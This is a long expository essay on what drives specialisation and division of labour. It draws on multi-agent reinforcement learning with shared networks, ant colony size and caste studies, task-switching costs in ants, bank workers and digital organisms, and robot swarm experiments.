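Since a large enough shared network with IDs can represent any set of roles, any argument against sharing has to be about training. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that sharing can reduce but not widen the range of policies open to a team, but finds that sharing changes only constant factors in its results on learning efficiency. That wouldn't help a team whose roles were among the policies lost, but a shared network with IDs and enough weights need not lose them.

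Christianos and colleagues proposed that agents with a shared network interfere with each other's learning. In their restaurant example, waiters and cooks have almost nothing in common, so an update that improves the network for the waiters may make it worse for the cooks. They first considered whether one network was too small for all the roles, but came to doubt this when larger networks with agent IDs still failed at a simple task.

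Tessera and colleagues state the hypothesis more precisely. They expect the conflict to be worst when agents make similar observations but should act differently, because the network then has to produce opposite outputs from nearly the same input. A network with only three weights can show how this happens. The weight $w$ applies to the observation, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ apply to the IDs of agents 1 and 2. Both agents observe the same thing, coded as 1, so the sum $w + v_i$ determines how strongly agent $i$ leans towards action A. Agent 1 should learn to do A and agent 2 to do B, and all the weights start at zero.

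Agent 1's experience raises $w$ and $v_1$ by equal amounts, and agent 2's experience lowers $w$ and $v_2$ by the same amount. The changes to $w$ cancel, so only the ID weights change. Tessera and colleagues measure such conflict by the cosine similarity of the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Here it is −0.5. If the observation consisted of nine such inputs instead of one, the similarity would be −0.9, and the agents would initially learn their roles at a tenth of the speed they would with separate networks. If the network received only the IDs, the similarity would be 0 and neither agent would interfere with the other's learning.

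The agents in this example do eventually learn their roles, so conflict alone only slows them down and cannot explain outright failure. In actual training, the updates come from noisy samples and rarely cancel exactly, so one agent's lucky streak can undo what another has learned. Real networks also have intermediate layers that all the agents share. Whether these effects are large enough to prevent roles from forming is an empirical question.

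It is also unclear how far the hypothesis applies to agents that start out alike. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that IDs ease the problem of identical policies, but expects interference to persist when agents have different abilities and goals. As a remedy, Christianos and colleagues group agents by how the environment responds to and rewards them, and let only agents in the same group share weights. Identical agents would all end up in one group. Christianos and colleagues recognise this, and leave the case where such agents should take on different roles to future work. Identical agents have no opposing goals at the outset, so interference can't explain why they are alike to begin with, but it could slow the growth of the small differences from which roles develop.

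If the trouble lies in training, a different design might allow agents to share a network and still specialise. Li and colleagues keep one set of weights but let each agent learn which weights to switch off. Tessera and colleagues train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes an agent's ID and produces the weights for that agent's policy. They acknowledge that the simplest form, which has no component common to all agents, is the same as training separate networks. Designs like these make it hard to say whether a team has one network or many, so a comparison between "shared" and "separate" networks depends on which weights the agents have in common.

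## Does a larger group cause more specialisation?

Three of the four explanations, all except the one about networks, give a reason to expect more specialisation in larger groups. A larger group can support more specialities, until coordinating them takes too much effort. The need for each kind of work is also steadier in a larger colony, so workers who are reluctant to do a task have less reason to take it on. Finally, each extra agent makes a shared resource, such as a single cooking pot, more crowded.

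Biologists have compared species, compared colonies of one species, and assembled laboratory groups of different sizes. If species with large colonies have more specialised workers, large colonies may have led to specialisation, specialisation may have allowed colonies to grow, or something else may have caused both. Even if size was the cause, it may have acted through natural selection over millions of years. Whether living in a larger group makes a worker specialise is a separate question that requires an experiment.

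### Large colonies and different bodies

According to *Temporal Polyethism and Worker Specialization in the Wasp, Vespula germanica*, workers in insect colonies of fewer than a hundred adults tend to do several kinds of work every day, while colonies of thousands or millions divide the work among highly specialised groups. The size–complexity hypothesis in biology is the idea that larger size favours more division of labour.

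Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, tested whether larger colonies have more division of labour in a group of ants that grow fungus for food. They collected data on 57 of the 252 species, whose colonies range from 16 workers to six million. They measured division of labour among workers by the variation in the width of workers' heads. Only 19 species had complete data, but among these, colony size was strongly related to variation in worker size. Every model with any support included colony size, and these models explained 77% to 82% of the variation in worker size. Daily and seasonal variation in temperature and rainfall had no significant effect.

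The study could not establish whether larger colonies or more division of labour came first. Leafcutter ants have the largest colonies and the most varied workers, but unlike the other species, they also farm with fresh leaves. Ferguson-Gow and colleagues suggest that changes in farming allowed colonies to grow, and that this growth led to more division of labour. However, the new kind of farming could also have directly favoured workers of different sizes.

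Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, used data on 794 ant species to try to work out the order of events. They counted physical castes, which are groups of workers with differently proportioned bodies. About three quarters of species had only one caste, and none had more than four. Species with larger colonies tended to have more castes, but so did species whose queens mated with more males. Those species also tended to have larger colonies.

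To separate these possible causes, they used three methods:

- Path analysis compares causal diagrams by how well they fit the correlations between traits. Among the 94 species with complete data, the only well-supported diagram had large colonies leading to several castes, with no direct effect of mating.
- Transition analysis estimates how often evolving lineages moved from one state to another. Among 436 species, several castes evolved only in lineages with more than 300 workers per colony.
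- Ancestral reconstruction estimates what extinct ancestors were like. Ancestors of lineages that evolved several castes had colonies of about 1,000 workers, compared with about 280 for those that kept a single caste. Both figures are very uncertain, and the range for the first runs from 137 to 9,065.

The three results agree, but they are not independent confirmations because they use overlapping data and the same set of estimated family trees. Among species with a single caste, however, path analysis supported the opposite order, with variation in worker size favouring larger colonies.

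Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, applied the same methods to reproduction. They classified the workers of 546 species by their physical ability to reproduce, but their causal tests used only 44 to 124 species. Path analysis suggested that large colonies and the loss of this ability favoured each other. Transition analysis supported only the effect of colony size, and only on workers' ability to mate. Complete sterility showed no link with colony size. Both methods supported an effect of colony size on the difference in size between queens and workers. Turner and colleagues describe their conclusions as robust to all three methods, but the differences in colony size in the ancestral reconstructions were not statistically significant.

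Together, these studies make it likely that large colonies favoured the evolution of specialised bodies in ants, but they do not show that identical agents will divide their work when there are more of them. An ant worker's caste is set during development and lasts for life, and in one leafcutter species the largest workers weigh 60 times as much as the smallest. One proposed cause, which has no counterpart among agents that only learn, is that workers in a large colony have little chance of replacing a dead queen and so give up less by evolving into helpers.

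The pattern in castes doesn't extend to bees and wasps either. Among bees, researchers have found two worker castes only in some stingless species, and they have found none in vespine wasps. Bell-Roberts and colleagues mention stings and the constraints of having wings as possible reasons. Workers with identical bodies can still divide their work by behaviour, so counting castes can miss behavioural specialisation, which matters most here.

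### Colonies of the same species

Comparing colonies within a species removes many of the differences between species. Holbrook, Barden and Fewell (2011), in *Division of labor increases with colony size in the harvester ant*, recorded which tasks ants performed in colonies of different sizes and found more division of labour in the larger ones. Larger harvester ant colonies show more division of labour even among colonies of the same age, so the pattern isn't explained by colonies getting older as they grow. A healthier queen or better food could still cause both larger size and more division of labour.

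Early in a colony's growth, however, division of labour between queens and workers can increase while the workers become less specialised. In *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits*, harvester ant workers performed a wider variety of tasks as their colonies grew to ten workers. The queens' range of tasks narrowed slightly as they handed over burdensome jobs they had done when founding the colony.

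The link between colony size and specialisation does not hold in every species. *Larger colonies do not have more specialized workers in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Dornhaus, Holley and Franks, 2009) reports an exception. The link may still hold in most species, but greater specialisation can't be an automatic consequence of having more workers.

Ramesh and Taborsky gave eleven groups of cichlid fish, each with a breeding pair and eight helpers, two tasks at once: clearing sand from a shelter and driving off a fish that eats eggs. Normalised mutual entropy, calculated for breeding males, breeding females and three size classes of helper, ranged from almost 0 in some groups to almost 1 in others. In 7 of the 33 trials, no fish did any work. When one fish began a task within five seconds of another finishing, it chose the same task 82% of the time, so the fish were more inclined to join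 in the same task than to take up the other one.

All the groups had ten fish, so this shows how much division of labour can vary when group size stays the same. A researcher who compared one group of five with one group of ten could easily mistake that variation for an effect of size. The finding isn't evidence against such an effect.

### Putting ants and bees into groups

The nearly identical clonal raider ants of the earlier experiments suit this question well because each ant can perform every task, including reproduction, and so could in principle live alone (*The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*). In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018), Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues kept these ants in colonies of 1 to 16 and observed them for 45 days, according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*. Larger groups had higher fitness and more division of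 labour between work inside and outside the nest.

This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of species, because the researchers chose the group sizes and the ants did not differ in caste or ancestry. But the largest groups had 16 ants, while the comparative studies include colonies of millions. The experiment shows that size can matter at the beginning of group life, but not that specialisation keeps increasing as colonies grow from 1,000 workers to 10,000.

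Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, found a similar effect in another task. They formed 36 colonies of four or eight ants, all 77 days old and from the same clonal line. They put a dead ant of another species into each colony three times, an hour apart, and recorded which ants tried to sting it. Each ant's defence score combined how often it tried to sting the intruder when it met it with how long it spent trying.

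Some ants stung repeatedly, while others met the intruder many times and never stung. The ants' rankings within their colonies were also somewhat stable. The rank correlation between the second and third trials was 0.41 in colonies of four and 0.46 in colonies of eight. Between the first and second trials it was 0.17 and 0.28, and only the correlation for the larger colonies was statistically significant. The difference between those two correlations is small, and significance was easier to reach for the larger colonies because they supplied twice as many ants.

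The variation between ants is better evidence. Small samples tend to understate variation, so the team repeatedly drew four ants at random from each colony of eight and calculated the standard deviation of their scores. It lay between 0.92 and 1.17 in 95% of the draws, compared with an average of 0.82 in the real colonies of four. Sample size alone therefore doesn't explain why ants in the larger colonies differed more.

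The trials took only a few hours, so they don't show that the defenders kept the job for life. Each colony also faced one intruder whatever its size, so the experiment changed the amount of work per ant along with the number of ants. Colonies of eight had half as much defending to do per ant as colonies of four.

Larger groups can evidently cause more specialisation even in animals without a history of selection for teamwork. In an experiment that Netz and colleagues cite, Holbrook, Kukuk and Fewell (2013) put together sweat bees that normally live alone. The groups repeatedly split into bees that dug the nest and bees that guarded it, and the bees specialised more when the researchers made the groups larger. Ants descend from a long line of social insects, so evolution could have given them a tendency to specialise in larger groups, but this explanation is less plausible for solitary bees.

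### What changes when a group grows

The simplest mechanism is that chance matters less in a larger group. If each of $N$ workers picks one of two tasks at random, half of them will be on each task on average, and the standard deviation of the share on one task is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{N}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

| Workers | Standard deviation of the share | Chance that a given task gets a fifth of the workers or fewer |
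|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 33 | 0.09 | 0.02% |

In a group of five, a task is often badly understaffed, and the need for it builds up until even reluctant workers respond. At a steady stimulus of 4, as in the earlier example, an ant with a threshold of 2 is four times as likely to respond as one with a threshold of 8. If the stimulus is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, its average is still 4, but the ants' average response probabilities are 0.47 and 0.25. The first ant is then less than twice as likely to respond. The same difference in thresholds therefore produces more specialisation when the stimulus is steady. Where thresholds fall with practice, a steady stimulus also gives the reluctant ant less practice.

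A model in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* suggests that larger groups are steadier mainly because of their size, and less because they divide their work more. Steadiness in a large colony is therefore not good evidence that specialisation benefits the colony much.

A growing group may also have less work per member. Suppose each of two tasks needs three workers at a time. In a group of six, where four prefer task A and two prefer task B, one of the four has to do B. In a group of twelve with the same mix and the same total amount of work, eight prefer A and four prefer B, so workers who prefer each task can fill it. This mechanism fails if the work grows in proportion to the group. Doubling the number of larvae in a colony doubles the work of feeding them, but may not double the work of repelling intruders.

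Bell-Roberts and colleagues suggest that larger colonies have more kinds of task, such as moving food and waste around a big nest, which may have helped castes to evolve. This explanation seems less likely to account for the laboratory results, since clonal raider ants need to forage, nurse and defend themselves whether there are four of them or eight.

Members of a large group could also get better information, because they meet more often or leave more signals. Pharaoh's ants, for example, forage in an organised way only in colonies of more than about 500 workers, perhaps because smaller colonies can't renew their scent trails before the scent evaporates. This is a better explanation of how a colony finds food efficiently than of why the same ants keep fetching it.

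Waiting times may be more relevant. A wasp that brings wood pulp to the nest has to find a builder to take it. If each builder is busy 70% of the time, independently of the others, the wasp finds at least one free builder 51% of the time if there are two builders and 97% of the time if there are ten. In a small colony, she may do better to build with the pulp herself. Anderson and Ratnieks (1999) modelled these delays and found that they shrink as the colony grows. They assume a division of labour, though, so their model explains why it works better in a large colony but not how it begins.

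### When a death upsets the balance

Netz and colleagues proposed a mechanism that depends on individuals joining and leaving the group. In their simulated groups of about 5, 10 or 33, each individual dies with probability 0.006 at each time step, and untrained newcomers arrive at random. At each step, an individual's experience of its current task rises by a tenth of the remaining gap to the maximum, while its experience of every other task falls by a tenth. A novice produces 1 unit of work per step and a fully experienced worker produces 2.

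About every five steps, an individual reconsiders and chooses the task $k$ with the highest score:

$$(1-f)\,\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} + f\left(1-\frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}\right).$$

Here $p_k$ is the agent's competence at task $k$, $L_k$ is how much work the group does on that task, and $f$ is the agent's responsiveness, which ranges from 0 (only competence counts) to 1 (only the group's shortages count). A newcomer is equally unskilled at every task, so unless $f$ is zero it chooses the task with the greatest shortage.

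With two tasks and a responsiveness of 0.6, a fully experienced worker leaves its task only when that task gets more than 61% of the group's work. If five such workers are split three to two and one of the two dies, the larger task's share rises to 75%, and one of the three switches. If 33 workers are split 17 to 16, one death among the 16 raises the larger share only to 53%, and nobody switches. Six of the 16 would have to die, without being replaced, before any of the 17 switched.

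Small groups also lose output because switching tasks turns an expert into a novice. Work per head starts to fall at a lower level of responsiveness in small groups than in large ones. The switching is done mostly by young individuals, who have little experience to lose, while older ones tend to keep their tasks. An observer could mistake this for a built-in programme of ageing, but individuals of every age follow the same rule.

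However, specialisation doesn't depend on this loss of skill, since individuals rarely change task even when $f = 1$. Practice makes them better at their current task but doesn't cause them to stay in it.

To find out what selection would favour, the model measures a group's fitness as

$$W = G - c\,\sigma,$$

where $G$ is the work done per head, $\sigma$ measures how unevenly the group spreads that work over its tasks, and $c$ is the penalty for unevenness. Moving one worker shifts the balance by 20 percentage points in a group of five and by 3 in a group of 33. A large group can therefore correct small imbalances precisely, which helps to explain why selection generally makes its members more responsive although they switch less. A small group often does better to put up with an imbalance than to pay for a clumsy correction. Its members also gain more from learning quickly, because they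 have to start again more often.

Even within the model, the effect of group size varies. With more than two tasks and high responsiveness, members of large groups can switch tasks more than members of small ones, because every arrival or death creates a slight imbalance that someone responds to. Five individuals with five tasks can each take one and keep it, so groups of about five switch less with five tasks than with three. In the larger groups, members switch more when there are more tasks, which counts against the idea that large groups specialise simply because they have more kinds of work to do.

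### Turnover or size itself

Netz and colleagues compare their model with two earlier simulations. Individuals' thresholds change with practice in the simulation by Gautrais, Theraulaz and colleagues (2002), while in the one by Jeanson, Fewell and colleagues (2007) they are fixed and differ from the start. In both, larger groups have steadier stimuli, so the same few individuals keep responding to each task. This effect comes from the number of individuals and would occur even if nobody died or joined. In the model by Netz and colleagues, size matters because turnover disrupts small groups more. Without turnover, group members in this model would specialise whatever the group's size.

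An experiment with fixed membership can help separate the effects of turnover from those of thresholds. In the defence experiment with clonal raider ants, the researchers formed the colonies two days before the trials, and no newcomers joined. The ants in the larger colonies still differed more from one another. Turnover explains that result poorly and thresholds explain it better, although the smaller amount of defending per ant remains a possible cause. Turnover could still matter a great deal over a lifetime in the wild, where a family of five may lose a member at any time.

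The models also differ in what they assume individuals know. An ant in a threshold model responds to the stimulus in front of it, whereas an individual in the model by Netz and colleagues compares how much work the whole group puts into each task. A fish in a family of ten might be able to do this, but an ant in a colony of 10,000 could not. Netz and colleagues also assume that group members never disagree about who should do what, and they point out that such conflicts may be especially common in small groups.

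The experiments with artificial agents described so far do not isolate the effect of team size. Mieczkowski and colleagues always trained two cooks, and when Amir and colleagues enlarged their teams, they also added tasks or escapees. A cleaner test would be to train teams of different sizes in the same kitchen, and then in kitchens where pots and orders increase in proportion to the number of cooks. If larger teams specialised more only when the kitchen stayed the same, the cause would be crowding or less work per cook rather than the number of cooks itself.

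The parallelizability formula of Mieczkowski and colleagues would be easy to misread in such a test, because the speed-up from one more cook falls as a team grows even when nothing is in short supply. With a pot for every cook and no congestion, the second cook doubles the output, the third multiplies it by 1.5 and the tenth by only 1.11. A low score for a team of ten therefore doesn't mean that the cooks are in each other's way. The test would have to compare the score with $N/(N-1)$, the highest value possible for a team of $N$.

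## Is the gain from practice or from less switching?

In the simulated groups of Netz and colleagues, a fully experienced worker produced twice as much as a novice. If real workers improve that much, specialists have an obvious advantage. But the time saved by switching tasks less often, another gain Smith identified, would favour specialists even if nobody improved with practice. Since both explanations predict specialists, finding them in a colony or an office doesn't show which is right.

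### Time within a task and time between tasks

Suppose a worker does $n$ pieces of work and changes task $m$ times. The total time is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau(e_i) + m\,c,$$

where $c$ is the time lost at each change, and $\tau(e_i)$ is the time that piece $i$ takes a worker who has already done $e_i$ pieces of that kind. Practice pays if $\tau$ falls as $e$ rises. Switching less pays if $c$ is above zero.

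Changing the order of the work can separate the effect of practice from the effect of switching. Suppose each piece takes a minute and switching tasks takes half a minute. A worker who alternates between 50 pieces of task A and 50 of task B switches 99 times, which takes 49.5 minutes. A worker who finishes all of A before starting B switches once, which takes half a minute. Both get the same amount of practice, so the difference comes almost entirely from switching. A worker who does 100 pieces of A saves only another half minute on switching, but gets twice as much practice at A.

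Small switching costs are therefore little reason to keep one job for years, but large ones can be a good reason. *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) gives the example of a honeybee that returns from foraging to nursing. The bee has to move to another part of the hive, and its glands have to change before it can feed the brood.

A specialist may work faster for reasons other than practice. She may have taken up the task because she was already good at it, or she may have more effort to spare for it. *Automation Enables Specialization* found in a field experiment that supermarket cashiers who scanned goods faster took longer to collect payment. Relieving them of payments could therefore speed up their scanning before they had any extra practice.

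### Do specialised ants work faster?

Dornhaus marked all 1,142 workers in 11 colonies of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, whose workers all have the same body form. She filmed each colony for at least three hours in each of three situations. In one, she took the roof off the nest, so the ants had to carry their brood to a new nest. In another, she offered the colony honey solution and dead flies after two weeks without food. In the third, the nest lacked a front wall and she supplied sand grains to build one. She measured an ant's specialisation on a task by the share of its trips made for that task, and its efficiency by the average duration of its first two trips.

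Specialist ants were no faster at carrying brood, fetching honey or fetching flies. They were slower at collecting sand grains, although specialisation accounted for only about 13% to 15% of the variation in the ants' speed rankings. Specialists often did most of the work on a task, but the ants that did the most were not consistently the fastest.

Carrying brood is the best test, because about 180 ants did it and their speed was more consistent from one trip to the next. Specialists had no advantage at this task either. The evidence is weaker for honey, flies and sand, where the duration of an ant's first trip did not significantly predict that of its second, so two trips may be too few to show how good an ant was. Only 29 ants fetched flies. Dornhaus did not measure load size, but she thinks bigger loads are unlikely to have made up for slower trips.

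Dornhaus cites research showing that bumblebees and honeybees need time to learn to handle particular flowers, and earlier studies found that *T. albipennis* workers improved at moving nest. But in many cases most of the improvement came right after the first attempt. If learning is that quick, a generalist can also get enough practice to nearly reach its best performance.

For example, suppose that a trip takes a novice 100 seconds and that each trip halves the distance to a best possible time of 60 seconds:

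$$\tau(e) = 60 + 40\left(\tfrac12\right)^{e}.$$

A specialist that has made 20 trips for one task needs 60 seconds per trip, and a generalist that has made five trips for each of four tasks needs 61. Learning a task adds about 80 seconds (40 + 20 + 10 and so on), so the generalist spends 240 seconds more on learning over its life than the specialist. This is the fixed cost of learning on which Rosen based his argument. Over 1,000 trips it is only 0.4% of the working time, so practice gives the ants almost no reason to specialise, even though it makes all of them faster.

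*T. albipennis* workers can live for several years in the laboratory, so Dornhaus's ants may well have had time to master all four tasks. That would explain why specialists were not faster, but not why the ants' speeds differed so much. The quickest brood-carrying trip took 100 seconds and the slowest took 4,363. Something other than specialisation made some ants far slower, and Dornhaus could not identify it.

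In ant species with physical castes, large workers are better at jobs such as cutting leaves or defence and worse at looking after brood. They differ because of their bodies, so this is not evidence that practice improves performance.

### Repetition and variety at a bank

Office records can show the effects of practice and switching at once. Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, analysed 598,393 tasks that 111 workers at a Japanese bank completed over two and a half years. The workers processed home loan applications, which passed through 17 stages, such as typing in details from a form or requesting a credit report. A task took 2.7 minutes on average. A computer system assigned the work and moved people to another stage when applications piled up there, so managers are less likely to have given the more varied work to the better staff.

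Within a day, repetition helped more than variety. Each task cut the time for later tasks of the same kind that day by about 0.034%, and for tasks of other kinds by about 0.012%. Staats and Gino calculate that someone who had done only one kind of task all day would do the hundredth task 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% faster for someone who had divided the day equally between four kinds, a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

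Over many days, the advantage reversed. After 10,000 tasks, a worker who had done four kinds every day would be 23% faster than one who had always done the same kind. Experience at first made people faster and later made them slower, and the benefit of repeating one task wore off sooner than the benefit of varied work. Staats and Gino suggest that workers get bored, or that what they learn from one task helps with another, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

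The 23% comes from the fitted model, not from a direct comparison between two groups of workers. The average worker did about 5,400 tasks of all kinds during the period, so probably very few did anything like 10,000 of one kind. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. The stages were also much alike and none required special training, so typing in one form may well make a worker quicker with the next. Practice carries over little between tasks as different as baking bread and making shoes.

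The first task after a switch took longer than average, and so did the second, though by less. Workers who had switched many times lost less time at each switch, at least up to a point. In the formula, practice therefore reduces $c$ as well as $\tau$, and generalists get the practice that reduces $c$.

Staats and Gino recommend keeping people on one task during the day and giving them different tasks on different days. This avoids most of the switching without creating lifelong specialists. At least in simple clerical work, their results therefore support specialising for a day to reduce switching, but count against specialising for years to gain practice.

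More demanding work may favour specialists for longer. In *A Matter of Balance*, a study of 88 people doing 5,711 software maintenance tasks, specialisation made workers more productive, and too much variety could hinder them. Staats and Gino note that fixing a software fault in such studies took about two and a half days, so there was much more to learn about each kind of fault and probably less risk of boredom.

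### Delays between tasks in ants

Ants also seem to lose time when they change task. For *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* (2017), researchers recorded the behaviour of every worker in 44 colonies. They measured the interval between bouts of work, when an ant rested, groomed itself or wandered around the nest. In certain cases, the interval was significantly shorter when the ant returned to the same task than when it switched to another.

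The delay occurred in all groups of active workers, however specialised they were, so specialists were not simply ants that had unusual trouble changing tasks. Any ant could save time by switching less often.

This is some of the little direct evidence of a switching cost in real insects, but the ants chose their own tasks. An ant that has just fed one larva may quickly feed another because it is close by. The ant may also have a low threshold for feeding larvae. The delay in changing tasks is a real switching cost under the first explanation, but reflects the ant's disposition under the second. An experimenter could tell these apart by placing the next task at the same distance whether or not it was the same kind of work.

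It is also unclear how much the lost time matters to a colony. In Dornhaus's colonies of the related species, more than half of the workers did none of the four tasks she filmed. If so many ants are idle, a few extra minutes of rest between tasks may have very little effect on the colony.

### Evolving groups that pay to switch

Dornhaus had named lower switching costs as a possible benefit of specialisation. She later helped test whether natural selection would respond to these costs in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor* (Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012). The study used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Goldsby's dissertation describes such experiments in detail.

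The digital organisms lived in groups of clones. They could perform nine logical operations, each of which gave access to its own limited resource. Each time an organism performed an operation, it took up to 5% of what was left of that resource, so repeating a single operation brought in less and less. Once a group had collected 500 units, it produced a mutated copy of itself, which replaced another group. The fastest way to reach 500 was to perform several operations, but a group could do this with either generalists or specialists.

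Goldsby then charged organisms 0, 25 or 50 cycles of processing time whenever they changed operation. She ran each condition 50 times, for 200,000 of Avida's time units followed by 1,000 without mutation, and measured the mutual entropy between organisms and operations. She repeated the experiment with groups that needed 250 or 1,000 units to reproduce. The values are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

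| Units a group needed | No switching cost | Cost of 25 cycles | Cost of 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

In the main experiment, with 500 units, division of labour more than doubled from no switching penalty to the highest penalty. The groups performed five or six kinds of operation in all three conditions, so a larger number of tasks doesn't explain the increase. In another version, where organisms could choose among 25 numbered roles, mutual entropy rose from 1.85 with no penalty to 2.50 with a penalty of 25 cycles. It then levelled off at 2.61, probably because the groups were already close to a complete division of labour.

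The experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect, because Goldsby changed the cost and kept the other conditions the same. However, it concerns evolution, so no organism had to learn during its life that switching was slow. Groups reproduced sooner if their inherited program kept each member at one operation, so those programs spread. The experiment also does not show how large the cost has to be in nature, because 25 cycles can't be converted into an amount of time for an ant.

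Because the members of a group had the same program, they needed some cue to behave differently. Goldsby and colleagues found groups that coordinated by communicating, by taking roles according to location, or by splitting a task into stages. Under high switching costs, many organisms also lost the ability to perform tasks without other group members present. Unlike people, who can learn a new trade, these organisms would have had to evolve the lost ability again. Goldsby and colleagues connect this loss of independence with the major transitions in evolution.

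### Robots on a slope

In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (2015), Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues used terrain to make switching between tasks slow. Teams of four simulated robots collected items at one end of an arena and brought them to a nest at the other. The ground was flat in some experiments, while in others a slope separated the items from the nest. The robots moved at 0.15 metres per second on the flat but at no more than 0.015 when climbing, so a metre of slope took them over a minute. An item dropped on the slope slid to the bottom at 1 metre per second. The set-up imitates leafcutter ants, some of which drop leaves from a tree while others carry them home.

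The researchers first gave the robots ready-made strategies and tried every combination. On the slope, the best team had two robots that stayed at the top and dropped items and two that collected them below. It brought in 144 items in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, the best team was four generalists, which brought in 120.

In the harder version, the robots started only with simple abilities such as moving towards a light, moving at random and picking things up. A program evolved rules for combining these abilities, selecting for the number of items the whole team brought home. On the slope, 13 of 22 runs produced teams in which most items were handled by more than one robot, while no runs on flat ground did. Some of the other runs on the slope got stuck with generalists, although specialists would have done better. The best evolved team collected 135 items, not significantly fewer than the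 best combination of ready-made strategies.

All robots in a team had the same rules and no fixed roles. In one typical run, all four went to the top at first, and after 500 to 1,000 seconds two were dropping items while two collected them. When items piled up at the bottom, more robots collected. The rules produced by selection therefore let robots divide the work during a single run and change roles as needed, without getting better at either job.

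The slope made it harder for robots to change places, but it also carried the items down faster than any robot could. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge both effects, but we cannot tell from their experiment how much each contributed. A conveyor belt on flat ground would help to separate them, because it would still move the items while robots could cross at full speed. If robots specialised there too, help with transporting items would be enough to produce specialisation without a steep climb.

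### Specialisation without switching costs

Some models support the idea that specialisation depends on switching costs. In *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, simple neural networks controlled simulated workers, and selection acted on their colonies. Without switching costs, specialisation stayed at zero. The colonies needed two tasks equally, but their workers all evolved to do one about three times as often as the other. The colonies still reached about 94% of the highest possible fitness, so there was little pressure to improve.

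The result depends on how the model's workers make decisions, though. In *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, workers also specialised when switching tasks lost them time. But specialisation could evolve without any direct benefit if selection strongly favoured having more workers on one task than on the other. This selection led to different thresholds, which produced specialisation as a by-product.

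Goldsby's experiments are evidence against the claim that switching costs are necessary. With no switching cost, mutual entropy rose from 0.07 when groups needed 250 units to 0.76 when they needed 1,000. A new group started with 900 units within reach. Goldsby's explanation is that groups needing more had to wait for fresh supplies, which they could collect fastest by working on all the resources at once. Part of the increase may come from the measure, because the groups that needed 1,000 units also performed seven or eight kinds of operation instead of four. Still, the explanation is plausible and resembles the advantage of spreading out that Amir and colleagues found under some rewards.

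Danger can have a similar effect. In another of Goldsby's experiments, groups had to perform two operations 250 times each, and one operation carried a 25% risk of death per attempt. The organisms evolved to do the safe operation when young, at an average age of 453 cycles, and the dangerous one later, at 750, although their ancestor did them in the opposite order. In one group, each organism did the safe operation, copied itself, repeated both steps, and then kept doing the dangerous operation until it died. The young and the old did different work, as in a honeybee colony, but an organism that lived long enough did both kinds.

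In Meyer and Bahar's *Division of Labor in the Absence of Task-Switching Costs*, simulated agents could either forage, which was risky, or socialise, which let them share food, but they could not do both at once. Some agents evolved to avoid foraging, even though switching tasks carried no penalty. However, Meyer (2018), in *Evolving specialization in an agent-based model without task-switching costs*, found that the specialisation appeared to be temporary. It is also debatable whether an agent that stays safe and eats what others gather is doing a job for the group.

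Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring (2015), in *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences*, propose another cause. In their model, randomly assembled groups need some members to do one part of a job and some to do the other. The rarer type is more valuable, so selection can keep both types in the population. The resulting differences are inherited, unlike those between the bank workers or between Ferrante and colleagues' identical robots.

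Meyer and Bahar accept a weaker claim, that specialisation can evolve only if there is some kind of trade-off, such as a penalty for switching tasks. Even this weaker claim is limited to what selection favours and doesn't cover everything that can happen within a lifetime. In the model of Theraulaz and colleagues, ants became lasting specialists although they lost no time by switching and gained no skill from practice.

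## How do the level and steadiness of task demand matter?

In the model of Theraulaz and colleagues, the colony needed the same amount of each kind of work throughout, but real groups rarely have such steady needs. "Demand" can also mean several things, which may affect specialisation differently. In a restaurant, it could mean the number of orders per cook, the balance between chopping and washing up, the number of different jobs the menu requires, or how much any of these changes from one evening to the next.

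### The amount, balance and number of tasks

Theories differ on whether more work per head makes agents more specialised. If ants respond to stimuli, a heavy workload should make them more alike, because it draws in even reluctant workers. Ito and Higginson (2025), in *Specialism and generalism in social animals in variable environments*, predict the opposite. In their model, generalists can finish everything when there is little to do, so a colony benefits from the greater ability of specialists only when it has a lot of work. The two predictions are compatible, because the first is about how existing workers behave and the second is about which workers natural selection favours. The defence experiment with clonal raider ants fits the stimulus account, but group size in that experiment changed along with the work per head.

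A large group can specialise even when some tasks need much more work than others, as long as the proportions stay steady. If four fifths of the work is foraging, four fifths of the workers can be foragers. In a group of five, however, a task that takes a tenth of the group's effort keeps one member busy only half the time, so whoever does it will probably do something else as well.

An uneven balance between tasks also makes specialisation harder to measure. In *Task allocation in a cooperative breeder reflects current needs, not early-life experience*, a study of thirty cichlid helpers, only five fish often dug, and most mainly defended. The index of specialisation measured how far each fish's division of time differed from the average for all the fish. It therefore made the few diggers look like specialists and the many defenders like generalists, although a fish that only defends is as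 specialised as one that only digs. The fish's overall score did not differ detectably from chance, but helpers readily adjusted to what the group needed at the time.

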